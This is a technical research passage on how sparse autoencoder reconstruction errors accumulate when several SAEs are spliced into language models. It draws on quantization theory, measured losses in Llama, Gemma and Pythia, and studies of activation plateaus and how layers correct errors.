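In the simple model, layers with a gain above 1 don't make the error from a joint splice larger than the sum of the errors from splicing each layer alone.

If only the SAE at site $k$ is spliced in, its error passes through the remaining $m - k$ stages and reaches the last site with mean squared length $g^{2(m-k)}s^2$. Summing this over all $m$ sites gives exactly $D_m$. If the damage is proportional to squared error, the joint increase therefore equals the sum of the single increases, and the interaction term is zero whatever the gain. Amplifying layers increase the damage from an early splice even when it is the only one.

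A positive interaction term must therefore have another cause. The errors may share a direction, or the SAEs may make larger errors on altered inputs than on clean ones. The layers may also respond to a large error out of proportion to its size. If none of these applies, the sum of 1.67 nats is the right prediction for GPT-2 small, even if the gain isn't 1.

Single splices give some information about gain. If $g^2$ were well above 1, an early splice should increase the loss more than an equally inaccurate late one. Dividing Bloom's loss increases by the fraction of variance left unexplained gives about 6 at layer 3, about 2 at layers 7 and 9, and about 4 at layer 11. No constant gain fits these values, even allowing for rounding in his base loss.

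### What quantization research has proved and measured

Rounding a trained model's weights resembles a joint splice because every layer introduces an error that changes the input to later layers. Researchers have studied rounding far more than joint splicing.

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, prove the closest thing to a rule for adding errors. Let $t_l^2$ be the expected squared rounding error in weight matrix $l$, divided by the squared size of the matrix. The theorem states that for small enough $t_l$,

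$$\mathbb{E}[\text{perplexity after rounding}] \approx \text{original perplexity} + \sum_l \alpha_l\, t_l^2,$$

where $\alpha_l$ depends on the matrix but not on the rounding method. The increases are in perplexity where the interaction term uses nats, but for small increases the two scales agree on what counts as adding.

The proof expands perplexity around the trained weights, and each assumption removes something from the expansion:

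- The trained weights are at a local minimum of perplexity, which removes the first-order term. Unbiased rounding would do the same job, because its errors average to zero.
- Perplexity is a smooth function near those weights (three times continuously differentiable), so the second-order expansion is accurate for small errors.
- The matrix of second derivatives, rescaled by the sizes of the weight matrices, is close to diagonal, with a single constant for each weight matrix. This removes the cross terms between layers. It also means that only the size of a matrix's rounding error matters, whichever way it points.

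Malinovskii and colleagues checked the last assumption on OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, using samples of at most 1,800 weights at a time. The full second-derivative matrix for one of the model's attention weight matrices would have hundreds of billions of entries. They don't say how small the errors must be for the result to hold.

Their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B partly fills that gap. To find each $\alpha_l$, their method adds random noise to one weight matrix at a time, at 15 strengths, and fits the resulting rise in perplexity. They then compared the predicted perplexity with the measured one after rounding the whole model. This is much like comparing the sum of the loss increases from single splices with the increase from splicing every layer at once. The predictions were close above about 3 bits per weight and failed below that. At 3.25 bits, their rounding method gave perplexities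 between 6.6 and 7.1, against 5.6 for the original, an increase of 0.17 to 0.24 nats. So the errors added up as predicted when the total damage to the model was roughly what one or two SAE splices cause.

**Measuring the recursion.** Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured almost exactly the recursion above, with squared errors divided by the squared size of the clean activation:

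$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l.$$

The gain $G_l$ comes from running the altered activation through the original layer, and the new error $Q_l$ from running the clean activation through the rounded layer. Both were measured in five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with weights rounded to 3 bits. The formula closely reproduced the accumulated error, even though it leaves out all correlations between inherited and new errors. Inherited error was larger than new error at every depth.

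The gains varied with model size. Relative to the signal, the error kept growing through the middle layers of small models, while in larger ones it mostly stayed the same or shrank slightly. The smallest model kept only 31% of its above-chance benchmark performance and the largest kept 88%, although the new errors were also smaller in the larger models. Because $G_l$ is relative to the signal, a value below 1 doesn't mean that the layer removed any error. A layer that doubled the squared length of the clean stream and left the error unchanged would have a $G_l$ of 0.5.

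Chen, Beyer and colleagues kept the correlation term that Zhou and colleagues dropped. In the trained Qwen3-32B, each layer's change in error tended to oppose the error already present in its input. Through the first 48 layers, this cancelled half of what the layers would otherwise have added. In a randomly initialised copy of the model, the correlation was close to zero and the final error was 5.5 times as long as in the trained model, even though rounding distorted the two sets of weights almost equally. To test whether the opposition mattered, the researchers changed the directions of the errors in layers 17 to 48 but kept their lengths. Removing the opposing part made the final relative error 2.9 times as large, and reversing the opposing errors made it 8.4 times as large.

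Whether this is a case of opposed errors at a gain of 1 or of a lower gain depends on how a layer's response to its altered input is counted. Chen, Beyer and colleagues count it as part of the new error, whereas the recursion above counts it as gain. When they separated the response from the rounding, the response accounted for 99.9% of the opposition and the rounding for less than 0.1%. In the recursion's terms, the trained layers have a lower gain, and the new errors are nearly uncorrelated with the old ones. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' success in ignoring the correlations.

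The averages in this analysis also leave out about 0.28% of token positions, where the error grew so large that it could have dominated the averages. Because $D_k$ is an average of squares, a few such tokens could also dominate it in a joint splice.

### Why SAE splices break the assumptions

SAE errors are much larger than those from 4-bit rounding. A single SAE can move the activation by about a quarter of its typical distance from the average activation. In Qwen3-32B, 4-bit rounding in all 64 layers together moved the final activation by about 15% of its length on web text. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures distance from the average activation and the second from zero, but the errors from ten or twelve splices are clearly much larger than the small errors the theorem needs.

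Activations are not at a local minimum of the loss either. Training brings a model's weights close to a point where no small change would lower the average loss, but shifting the activation on a particular token in the right direction would still make the actual next token more likely. If activations were at a minimum, Zeng and colleagues could not have lowered the loss by choosing where to splice. SAE errors can therefore have a first-order effect on the loss, and the exception for unbiased errors doesn't apply if reconstructions are consistently too short.

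Finally, the rounding error in a weight matrix is fixed before the model sees any text, and rounding the other matrices doesn't change it (at least for methods that round each matrix separately). An SAE's reconstruction error depends on its input, which earlier splices have altered, so $s^2$ isn't a constant. Suppose an incoming squared error of $D_{k-1}$ adds $b\,D_{k-1}$ to the new squared error. Then

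$$D_k = (g^2 + b)\,D_{k-1} + s^2.$$

The sensitivity $b$ acts as extra gain. With $g^2 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$, errors multiply just as they do at $g^2 = 1.5$, even though the model's own layers shrink them. Unlike ordinary gain, a positive $b$ produces a positive interaction term, because its effect doesn't appear when only one SAE is spliced in. An SAE might instead discard part of the incoming error, which would make $b$ negative.

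### What a plot of the loss would look like

The curve of loss against number of splices is straight if errors add, steepens if they multiply and flattens if they level off, but only when the experimenter adds sites in a particular order. The order matters because the recursion follows the error just after each splice, while the loss depends on the error at the end of the model.

We assume that the sites are evenly spaced and that damage is proportional to squared error. If the experimenter adds SAEs from the last site backwards, each new SAE's error passes through one more stage than the previous one's, and the curve has the expected shapes. If the experimenter adds them from the first site forwards, each new error passes through one stage fewer, and the shapes for amplification and attenuation swap.

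| Case | Adding earlier sites | Adding later sites | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated, $g^2 = 1$ | Straight | Straight | Zero |
| Uncorrelated, $g^2 > 1$ | Steepens | Flattens | Zero |
| Uncorrelated, $g^2 < 1$ | Flattens | Steepens | Zero |
| Aligned, $g^2 = 1$ | Steepens | Steepens | Positive |

Packing more sites into the same stretch of layers leaves the total gain across the stretch unchanged, so each stage has a gain closer to 1. If the errors are uncorrelated, the curve is then close to a straight line even when the layers amplify errors.

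The published curve for Llama-3.1-8B is hard to match to any row. Chen, Engels and Tegmark report a loss of 3.55 nats with three SAEs, almost 10 with five and 7.83 with seven, but their sets aren't nested, and losses that high are well outside the range where damage is proportional to squared error. A cleaner test would use accurate SAEs with many active latents, add nested sets of sites in both orders, and measure damage with KL divergence. It would also record the squared error after each splice to measure the gain directly.

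Separating alignment from amplification requires an intervention, and a simple one would be to reverse the error at alternate sites. At those sites, the experimenter replaces $\tilde{x}$ with $2\tilde{x} - \text{SAE}(\tilde{x})$ instead of $\text{SAE}(\tilde{x})$, which gives an error of the same size in the opposite direction. For small errors, this doesn't change the KL divergence from each splice alone, and if the errors are uncorrelated, it doesn't change the joint KL divergence either. If the errors are aligned and the gain is near 1, they largely cancel, and the joint KL divergence should fall well below the sum of the single-splice values.

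## Losses measured with several residual-stream dictionaries in place

Few researchers have published a language model's loss with several SAEs in place at once. The most detailed figures come from Chen and colleagues, who spliced between one and fifteen SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. The model's perplexity was about 35 with three SAEs and almost 20,000 with five.

### Llama-3.1-8B with one to fifteen SAEs

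The SAEs come from Llama Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of the model. Each has 131,072 latents and a TopK activation function that keeps 50 of them active.

| SAEs | Layers | Loss (nats) | Perplexity | Loss predicted by addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.60 | 13 | |
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 35 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| 5 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 9.88 | 19,500 | 4.0 to 5.0 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 12, …, 28 | 7.83 | 2,500 | 4.7 to 6.2 |
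| 10 | 3, 6, 9, …, 30 | 9.89 | 19,700 | 5.8 to 8.0 |
| 15 | 2, 4, 6, …, 30 | 11.00 | 60,000 | 7.5 to 11.0 |

The loss column comes from Chen and colleagues' chart. The last column is a rough estimate because it depends on the unmodified model's loss, which the chart shows as a line without a number. In the same chart, the loss fell to 2.25 nats when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model to match its original predictions with the layer-16 SAE in place. The unmodified model's loss is probably no higher than that, so a base loss between 2.0 and 2.25 nats seems reasonable, though the lower figure is a guess.

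On that assumption, the SAE at layer 16 alone raises the loss by 0.35 to 0.6 nats, more than any of Bloom's twelve SAEs does in GPT-2 small. The last column is based on the further assumptions that every other SAE would raise the loss by the same amount on its own, and that these increases add.

The loss with three SAEs fits well with the assumption that their separate loss increases add up, and the fit would be exact if the base loss were about 2.13 nats. With five SAEs, the same assumption gives a loss of at most 5 nats, but the measured loss is nearly twice that.

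The series includes a single-splice loss only for layer 16, and the SAEs at other layers may be much worse, so these results don't establish that errors start to compound between three and five SAEs. The five-SAE result would be consistent with addition if each of those other SAEs raised the loss by a little over 1.5 nats on its own, roughly three to four times as much as the one at layer 16.

The five-SAE, ten-SAE and fifteen-SAE sets all have losses near 10 nats or above. They share layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, because multiples of 6 are also multiples of 2 and 3. Layers 12 and 24 also appear in the seven-SAE set, and layer 30 appears in the three-SAE set, but layers 6 and 18 appear only in the three worst sets. If the SAE at layer 6 or layer 18 is very inaccurate, perhaps because it mishandles the enormous activation values on the first token, it could account for much of the jump from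 3.55 to 9.88 nats without any compounding. Two more runs, one with only the layer-6 SAE in place and one with only the layer-18 SAE, would test this.

Even then, the seven-SAE result would need explaining, because that set contains neither of the suspected SAEs and its loss is still at least 1.6 nats higher than adding the individual SAEs' loss increases would predict.

### Why five SAEs did more damage than seven

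The dip at seven SAEs could come from their placement rather than their number, because the sets of layers aren't nested. Going from five SAEs to seven removes the SAEs at layers 6, 18 and 30 and adds SAEs at layers 4, 8, 16, 20 and 28.

The SAE at layer 30 may be responsible, because the model has very few layers left to process its output, whereas the seven-SAE set stops at layer 28. But this SAE can't be severely harmful on every input, since the three-SAE set also includes layer 30 and its loss is only 3.55 nats. It could still fail on inputs that four earlier SAEs have damaged, which would be compounding in the proper sense.

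A general tendency for early or late splices to do more harm doesn't explain the dip either. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) compared single splices at different depths and found that later ones preserved the original model's output much more closely, although the improvement wasn't steady from layer to layer. If Llama-3.1-8B behaves the same way, the seven-SAE set should do more damage than the five-SAE set, because it has more SAEs and they are slightly earlier on average (layer 16 compared with layer 18).

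The dip also appeared in the fine-tuned version of the model, whose loss was lower with seven SAEs (2.78 nats) than with five (2.94). Both of those models still predicted text reasonably well, which is evidence that the dip isn't just noise among models that no longer work. The particular layers in the five-SAE set seem to be hard to replace. The SAEs at layers 6 and 18 are the most likely causes, for the reason already given, but six total losses aren't enough to identify which SAEs are responsible.

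### What a loss near 10 nats means

Chen and colleagues point out that a loss of almost 10 nats is worse than that of a unigram model, which ignores context and gives every token its overall frequency in text. To get a rough number for that level, suppose that token frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the $k$-th most common token is $1/k$ times as frequent as the most common one. For a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, the unigram loss is then

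$$\ln H_N + \frac{1}{H_N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\ln k}{k}, \qquad H_N = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}.$$

If token frequencies followed Zipf's law, predicting text from a table of those frequencies would give a loss of about 8.1 nats per token for Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Real frequencies depart from Zipf's law, so the true loss could be somewhat different. If 8.1 is about right, the model with seven SAEs predicts text roughly as well as the frequency table, and the models with five, ten and fifteen SAEs do worse.

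A second reference level is uniform guessing, which has a loss of $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$ nats for this vocabulary. With fifteen SAEs, the loss is 0.76 nats lower than that, so the geometric-mean probability of the correct token is about 1 in 60,000, roughly twice that of uniform guessing.

Neither level is a ceiling. The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, which has no upper limit as $p$ goes to zero, so a confidently wrong model can do worse than one that guesses uniformly. Take a broken model that puts 99.9% of its probability on the same token at every position and spreads the rest evenly. If that token is right 5% of the time, the loss is

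$$0.05 \times 0.001 + 0.95 \times 18.67 \approx 17.7 \text{ nats}.$$

If the model instead puts only 50% on its top token, the loss falls to about 11.9 nats, although its predictions still don't depend on the text. In this range, the loss depends mostly on how a broken model spreads its probability. A 2-nat difference between two such models, like the one between five SAEs and seven, therefore can't be read as a difference in how much information the SAEs have destroyed.

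The five-SAE set is contained in the ten-SAE set, so comparing their results isolates the effect of adding SAEs at layers 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27. Adding them raises the loss by only 0.01 nats because the first five SAEs had already degraded the model so much that it had little performance left to lose. The small increase is therefore not evidence that the added SAEs are nearly perfect.

The same problem undermines the addition test for the larger sets. With a base loss of 2.0 nats, addition predicts exactly the measured loss of 11.0 nats for fifteen SAEs, but only by coincidence. The joint loss levels off while the sum of single-splice losses keeps growing, so the two must cross at some number of SAEs.

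Researchers could make high losses easier to compare by dividing the spliced model's logits by a constant, fitted on separate text to minimise the loss. A large enough constant makes the predictions nearly uniform, so the fitted loss shouldn't go noticeably above the uniform-prediction loss of 11.76 nats. Overconfidence would then be a less likely explanation for any loss still above the unigram level. A simpler precaution is to report how often the model's top prediction is right.

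### Gemma-2-9B

Poduval and colleagues trained their own SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model. Each SAE has 65,536 latents, 160 of them active on average. They spliced in sets of four, five and seven SAEs at once, between layers 2 and 26. With ordinary SAEs, loss rose by 1.59 to 2.37 nats across the three sets, which multiplies perplexity by 5 to 11.

The damage is severe, but much less than in Llama-3.1-8B, where seven SAEs raised the loss by at least 5.6 nats. The Gemma SAEs have about three times as many active latents per token as the Llama SAEs. None of them is in the last 15 layers, while the Llama sets reach almost to the end of the model. Either difference might explain the gap, as might some other difference between the two models.

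The Gemma sets test the effect of the number of SAEs more cleanly than the Llama sets do, because the seven-SAE set keeps the four-SAE set's sites (layers 2, 10, 18 and 26) and adds layers 6, 14 and 22. The four SAEs increase the loss by at least 1.59 nats, or about 0.40 each on average. The losses for the two sets can differ by at most 0.78 nats, so the three extra SAEs add at most 0.26 nats each on average.

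In the simple model with a gain of 1 and uncorrelated errors of constant size, seven SAEs would do 1.75 times as much damage as four. The measured ratio is at most 1.49. The loss here is well below the unigram level, so saturation can't easily explain the shortfall. The SAEs at layers 6, 14 and 22 may be better than the others, or neighbouring SAEs may fail to reconstruct the same information. If the SAE at layer 2 or layer 10 loses a feature, an SAE at layer 6 that loses the same feature may do little extra harm.

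Llama's curve rose sharply between three and five SAEs, while Gemma's grew more slowly than the number of SAEs. So if the dictionaries are accurate enough, adding SAEs at more sites in the same stretch of a model does not necessarily make the loss rise sharply. This conclusion is based on only two sets of sites in one model, with one setting for the number of active latents.

Poduval and colleagues also ran both kinds of forward pass on Gemma. The comparison is more useful for the residualized SAEs than for the ordinary ones, because the last residualized reconstruction inherits some of the earlier errors even when every SAE reads clean input. In that clean-input pass, the residualized SAEs raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.06 nats. When each SAE read activations altered by the earlier splices, the loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09 nats, at least twelve times as much.

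Over 90% of the joint damage disappears when the SAEs read clean activations. The later SAEs cause some of that damage because their inputs are unfamiliar. The rest comes from the model's own layers, which process the errors in a joint splice but can't affect the final reconstruction in a clean-input pass. The two totals don't show how much each source contributes.

### Pythia-1.4B

Pythia-1.4B is the only model for which researchers have published a numerical comparison, at each sparsity level, between a joint splice and the sum of its single splices. Poduval and colleagues found the large negative interaction terms for ordinary SAEs in this test, which used four SAEs and between 40 and 320 active latents.

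The same limit as in the larger Llama sets probably held down the joint loss here, which would explain why these values seem to contradict compounding error. The ordinary SAEs explained only 82% to 90% of the variance, so a typical error was 31% to 42% as long as the activation's typical distance from the average. Errors that large probably brought the joint loss close to the limit, although less so at 320 active latents than at 40.

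Overlapping errors could also make the interaction term negative. Suppose two SAEs both drop a rare feature, and losing it raises the loss by 0.2 nats. Each SAE alone then raises the loss by 0.2 nats, and so do the two together if the layers between them don't restore the feature. The interaction term is −0.2 nats, even though the model is far from broken. A negative value can therefore mean either that the SAEs damage the model so much that further errors add little loss, or that their errors overlap. Telling these apart would require checking whether the interaction term stays negative as the SAEs get more accurate and every loss increase gets small.

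The test on Pythia shows that the sum of single-splice losses can overestimate the joint loss as well as underestimate it, and that the overestimate is large for inaccurate SAEs.

### Removing the error terms from a circuit

Researchers who trace circuits sometimes run something close to a joint splice without setting out to measure one. One example is the work of Marks and colleagues on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. They tested four versions of the task and scored each circuit $C$ by its faithfulness,

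$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form. $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit. To score a circuit, the researchers replace everything outside it with its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit shows the same preference as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the averages alone.

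The units of these circuits are latents and error terms, and lowering the threshold for inclusion adds more of them. Fewer than 100 units accounted for most of the model's performance. This count treats each error term as one unit, but an error term is a whole vector, so comparing it with a single neuron would be unfair. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the error terms removed.

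As the threshold in that test approaches zero, the circuit takes in every latent and leaves out only the error terms, each replaced by its average. Every site then writes the SAE's output plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this is a joint splice, and the highest faithfulness such a circuit can reach is the joint splice's score.

When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors, they saw severe disruption, meaning that this score was low. Removing only the errors on attention and MLP outputs was less disruptive. Switching off a few latents could also destroy performance on the task, even with every error term still in place. Both the latents and the error terms therefore contain information needed to choose the verb.

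*RelP* (2025) repeated the experiment with a different method for estimating how much each unit matters. It also found that removing residual-stream errors was severely disruptive, while removing the other two kinds had a milder effect. The method affects which latents enter a small circuit, but it makes no difference once the circuit contains all of them. If both studies used the same SAEs, their results with all latents included should match, so the agreement adds little support.

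These results also can't be converted into nats. Choosing between "is" and "are" uses only a small part of what a language model has learned, and a joint splice could preserve that part while badly damaging the rest, or the reverse. There are no matching single-splice scores to add up either.

### Where only single-splice losses exist

For many public SAEs, the joint loss can still only be guessed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* places an SAE after each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, which is more SAEs than any of the Llama sets has. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, Google's collection for the Gemma 2 models, and have a total of 425,984 latents. At each layer, the researchers picked the SAE with the L0 closest to 100. But their forward pass includes fixed error terms, so it doesn't provide a joint loss.

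The single-splice losses available for Gemma Scope vary too much to give a useful prediction for many splices. Chen and colleagues tested SAEs of different sizes and sparsity levels, one at a time, on Gemma 2 models. Fine-tuning the models removed 30% to 55% of the increase in loss and left 0.01 to 0.17 nats, so the original increases must have been between about 0.014 and 0.38 nats. If losses add, 26 splices would raise the loss by anywhere from less than 0.4 nats to almost 10. He and colleagues also measured one splice at a time on Qwen3-1.7B.

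For GPT-2 small, the sum of 1.67 nats for Bloom's twelve SAEs remains a prediction, and results from larger models don't show whether it is likely to be too high or too low. In Llama, the loss with three SAEs was close to a rough additive estimate, but the loss with five was far above it. In Pythia, the loss with four SAEs was below the measured sum.

David Udell and his collaborators tried to connect SAEs throughout GPT-2 small, using the circuit-finding method of Marks and colleagues. The method scores each latent by multiplying its value by the derivative of the loss with respect to that value. It then estimates how much of one latent's effect passes through another, correcting for routes that would otherwise be counted twice. Udell tested whether the resulting graph explained why the model predicted a particular token.

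The most important latent near the output matched the model's top prediction for only two of five prompts. One was a latent for closing parentheses after "Copyright (C", and the other was for the word "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", where the model's top prediction was "hello", the most important latent seemed to be about code. Even in the two successful cases, following the graph backwards didn't help. The strongest upstream influences included latents with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations, and some of the same latents appeared for both prompts.

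Udell concludes that SAEs trained separately at each layer can't be combined into full explanations, and that methods spanning several layers are probably necessary. Five prompts are a small sample for such a broad claim. Without a joint loss, it is also unclear whether the latents failed because they had lost too much of the computation or because the graph poorly described what remained.

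## How the model's own layers enlarge or repair an error

In a joint splice, the model's own layers process every error before it reaches the next SAE. The recursion for accumulated error represents the layers' effect as a single number, the gain. Experiments that disturb a model at a single place suggest that the real gain varies with the error's direction, its size and the activation it is added to.

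### From one splice to the next

The skip connection carries an error $e$ forward unchanged, so a layer can enlarge or repair it only through the change in its own update, $f(x+e) - f(x)$.

Attention and the MLP both work on a normalised copy of the stream. Leaving out details that differ between models, normalisation divides the vector by its length. For a small error, the normalised vector changes by

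$$\frac{x+e}{\lVert x+e\rVert} - \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} \approx \frac{e_\perp}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

where $e_\perp$ is the part of the error at right angles to $x$. The other part only makes the vector longer or shorter, and normalisation removes it from what the layer sees. It stays in the stream, though. If a splice shortens the whole vector by 5%, the next update hardly changes, but it is now about 5% larger relative to everything before it. The formula also implies that an error of fixed length matters less in a longer vector. Residual streams usually get longer with depth, so an error that the skip connection merely carries along gradually loses influence.

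Attention spreads an error on one token to every later token that attends to it, because its output at each position is a weighted average of vectors computed from that position and the ones before it. The error can also change the weights. Suppose a token attends equally to 25 earlier tokens whose errors have the same length. The average of those errors is a fifth as long as each one if they are uncorrelated, but just as long if they all point the same way.

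### SAE errors against random errors

The best-known test of how a model's layers respond to SAE errors is Wes Gurnee's *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024). Gurnee used Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens, in 128-token passages. He replaced the activation $x$ at one layer at a time with its reconstruction or one of several controls, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions.

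| Replacement for $x$ | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The SAE's reconstruction | High |
| The reconstruction, rescaled to the length of $x$ | Slightly higher |
| A random vector at the same distance from $x$ | Much lower |
| A random vector at the same angle to $x$ | Much lower |
| $x$ itself, rescaled to the length of the reconstruction | Almost zero |

The SAE's reconstruction caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vector at the same distance, depending on the layer. It also increased the loss by two to four times as much. The whole distribution of KL values was higher for the SAE, so the higher averages weren't due to a few tokens with extreme values.

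For a single splice, the two rescaling controls rule out shortened reconstructions as the cause. Shortening the true activation had almost no effect, as the normalisation formula suggests, and correcting the length of the reconstruction didn't help. This may not hold for several splices, because the shortening accumulates.

Gurnee also considered whether errors build up across token positions. His random errors were independent from one token to the next, so attention could partly average them out, whereas SAE errors on neighbouring tokens might be correlated. He therefore repeated the experiment with a replacement only at token 32 and measured the KL divergence there and over the next 16 tokens, averaged over 16,000 passages.

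With an error at only one position, every type of replacement did less damage, but the SAE's reconstruction still caused more than twice the KL divergence of the random vector at token 32. The same was true at token 33, except at layer 11, the last layer, where an error has only one attention step in which to reach the next token. Because the gap persists, correlated errors across positions can't be the main reason for it. The lower KL divergence does show that errors at other positions add to the damage, though it's harder to say how strongly they compound. The experiment never altered two layers at once, so it doesn't measure compounding across depth.

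Gurnee also looked for properties of a token that predict a large gap between the SAE and the random vector. The best predictor was the gap for the same token at other layers, and how common the token was made no difference. This secondary result may matter more for joint splices. It means that SAE errors are especially harmful for some tokens throughout the model, and a joint splice would add such an error to those tokens at one site after another. The average loss could then depend heavily on a minority of tokens.

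### A fairer comparison

Gurnee suggested that his random vectors might be a poor baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model may largely ignore the directions in which they vary little. A random vector spreads its length over all directions, so much of that length would then have little effect on the output. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error. If the SAE's error lay entirely in directions that the model uses, the ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would mean that random errors have 22% to 45% of their squared length in those directions.

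In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this explanation with random errors that resemble the variation among real activations. For the first baseline, they drew two vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, and used the direction from one to the other. For the second, they used the difference between two real activations from unrelated text. At the same distance from $x$, both baselines generally caused a KL divergence much closer to the SAE's. At layer 6, the covariance-matched baseline nearly equalled the SAE's KL divergence, for SAEs with a range of L0 values. The match varied considerably between layers, and they do not explain why.

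Most of the gap seems to come from the model's tolerance of isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction. SAE errors are about as harmful as other errors in the directions where activations vary.

The better baseline affects how far other experiments apply, because many robustness studies use isotropic noise, but it doesn't make the splice less harmful. On Gurnee's figures, such noise would have to be about 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as an SAE error to do the same damage. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) gives a possible reason for the difference. If a layer acts on small errors through its matrix of derivatives, an error concentrated in the matrix's most sensitive direction is multiplied by the matrix's largest singular value (the most that the matrix can stretch any vector). Isotropic noise is multiplied by something closer to the average factor, which is much lower.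 The paper leaves a test with controlled errors to future work.

Lee and Heimersheim also extended SAE errors beyond their original length. The KL divergence stayed low at first, then rose roughly linearly. For SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activation, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 (two real activations at that layer are typically about 82 apart), then rose sharply. Errors from these SAEs are large but mostly harmless on their own. In a joint splice, errors from earlier sites could push the total past the length where the sharp rise begins.

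### Plateaus around real activations

The flat start of such curves is called an activation plateau. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the last token's vector in ten-token passages, near the start of GPT-2 small, in a random direction while keeping its length fixed. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started instead from a random vector with a realistic mean and covariance, the KL divergence rose immediately.

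KL divergence is always somewhat flat near zero, but that can't explain why real and random starting points differ. A second result in the same report, that moving towards other real activations leaves the plateau sooner, has held up less well. Moving in those directions partly subtracts the original activation, which is unusually damaging whatever else the direction contains. Heimersheim has since said that he is less confident in the result.

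Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced how the plateaus form in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model. They took pairs of texts that differ only in the last token, moved the activation in small steps from one text's value to the other's, and recorded the activations in later layers. For many pairs, the later activations stayed close to those of the first text for most of the way, then switched abruptly to those of the second. Each additional layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. Freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs had little effect. A version of the model without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves.

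The MLPs shrink errors inside a plateau and enlarge errors near its boundary, relative to the distance between the two texts' activations. These boundaries don't exist in untrained models, and they get sharper with training and model size, according to *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024). Larger models may therefore be better at repairing small errors and more sensitive to errors that cross a boundary.

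Direction matters here too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far they could push an early activation before the activation near the end of the model changed markedly. They fitted the response to

$$R = F\!\left(\sum_i w_i\,\lvert v_i\rvert^p\right),$$

where $v_i$ is the part of the push along direction $i$. With $p = 2$ and equal weights, only the total length of the push matters. A larger $p$ means that the model responds more strongly to a push along one of the directions than to an equally long mixture. The average exponent was 2.28 for pairs of SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B, and about 2.03 for random directions.

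The difference is small in practice. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as long as either direction alone to have the same effect, or 4% longer at $p = 2.28$. If the formula held for an even mixture of a hundred directions, the mixture would have to be about 33% longer. An SAE that leaves out one important latent should therefore do somewhat more harm than one that makes many tiny errors with the same total length. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take the result as evidence of error correction that protects individual features, but they acknowledge that plateaus could have other causes, such as a general pull back towards the region where real activations lie.

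### Missing layers and opposing layers

Larger interventions also do surprisingly little damage. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and deeper models were more robust. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had earlier reported that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

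Deleting layer $l$ introduces an error of exactly $-f_l(x_l)$. The small effect of this deletion could mean that later layers repair the error, or that the deleted layer was contributing little on most tokens. Separate evidence for repair comes from switching off an attention head, after which later components often change their output in ways that partly compensate for the loss. The amount of compensation varies a lot from head to head. Unlike a deletion, a residual-stream splice leaves every layer in place but rewrites the sum of everything the earlier layers have contributed. Gurnee gives this as the reason SAEs on attention outputs showed a smaller gap in his experiment, at 0.9 to 1.7 times the random baseline.

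Neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's updates even in an undamaged model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured an average cosine of about −0.2 between these updates. If two updates are equally long, the second layer removes a fifth of what the first added. The pattern appeared in five of the seven model families they examined, including Llama 3 and Gemma. It was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and developed during pretraining.

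To check that the second layer was responding to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's update up and down before passing it on. The second layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to the update. When they removed the update entirely, the second layer tended to restore some of it, especially early in the model.

They then examined the layer's matrix of derivatives, $J$, using its symmetrised version, $\tfrac12(J + J^\top)$. For an error along a unit eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the layer's response includes $\lambda$ times the error. Among the directions most prominent in the previous layer's update, the eigenvalues clustered near −1, where the layer cancels the error, and near 0.5, where it enlarges the error by half.

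These values put a lower limit on the gain but don't fix it. The squared gain along $v$ is

$$\lVert v + Jv\rVert^2 = 1 + 2\lambda + \lVert Jv\rVert^2 \ge (1+\lambda)^2,$$

and it reaches the limit only if the layer makes no change at right angles to the error. In that best case, the squared gain is 0 for directions with $\lambda = -1$ and 2.25 for those with $\lambda = 0.5$. An error divided between these two kinds of direction would shrink overall only if more than 56% of its squared length lay in the first kind. Nobody has reported how SAE errors divide between them.

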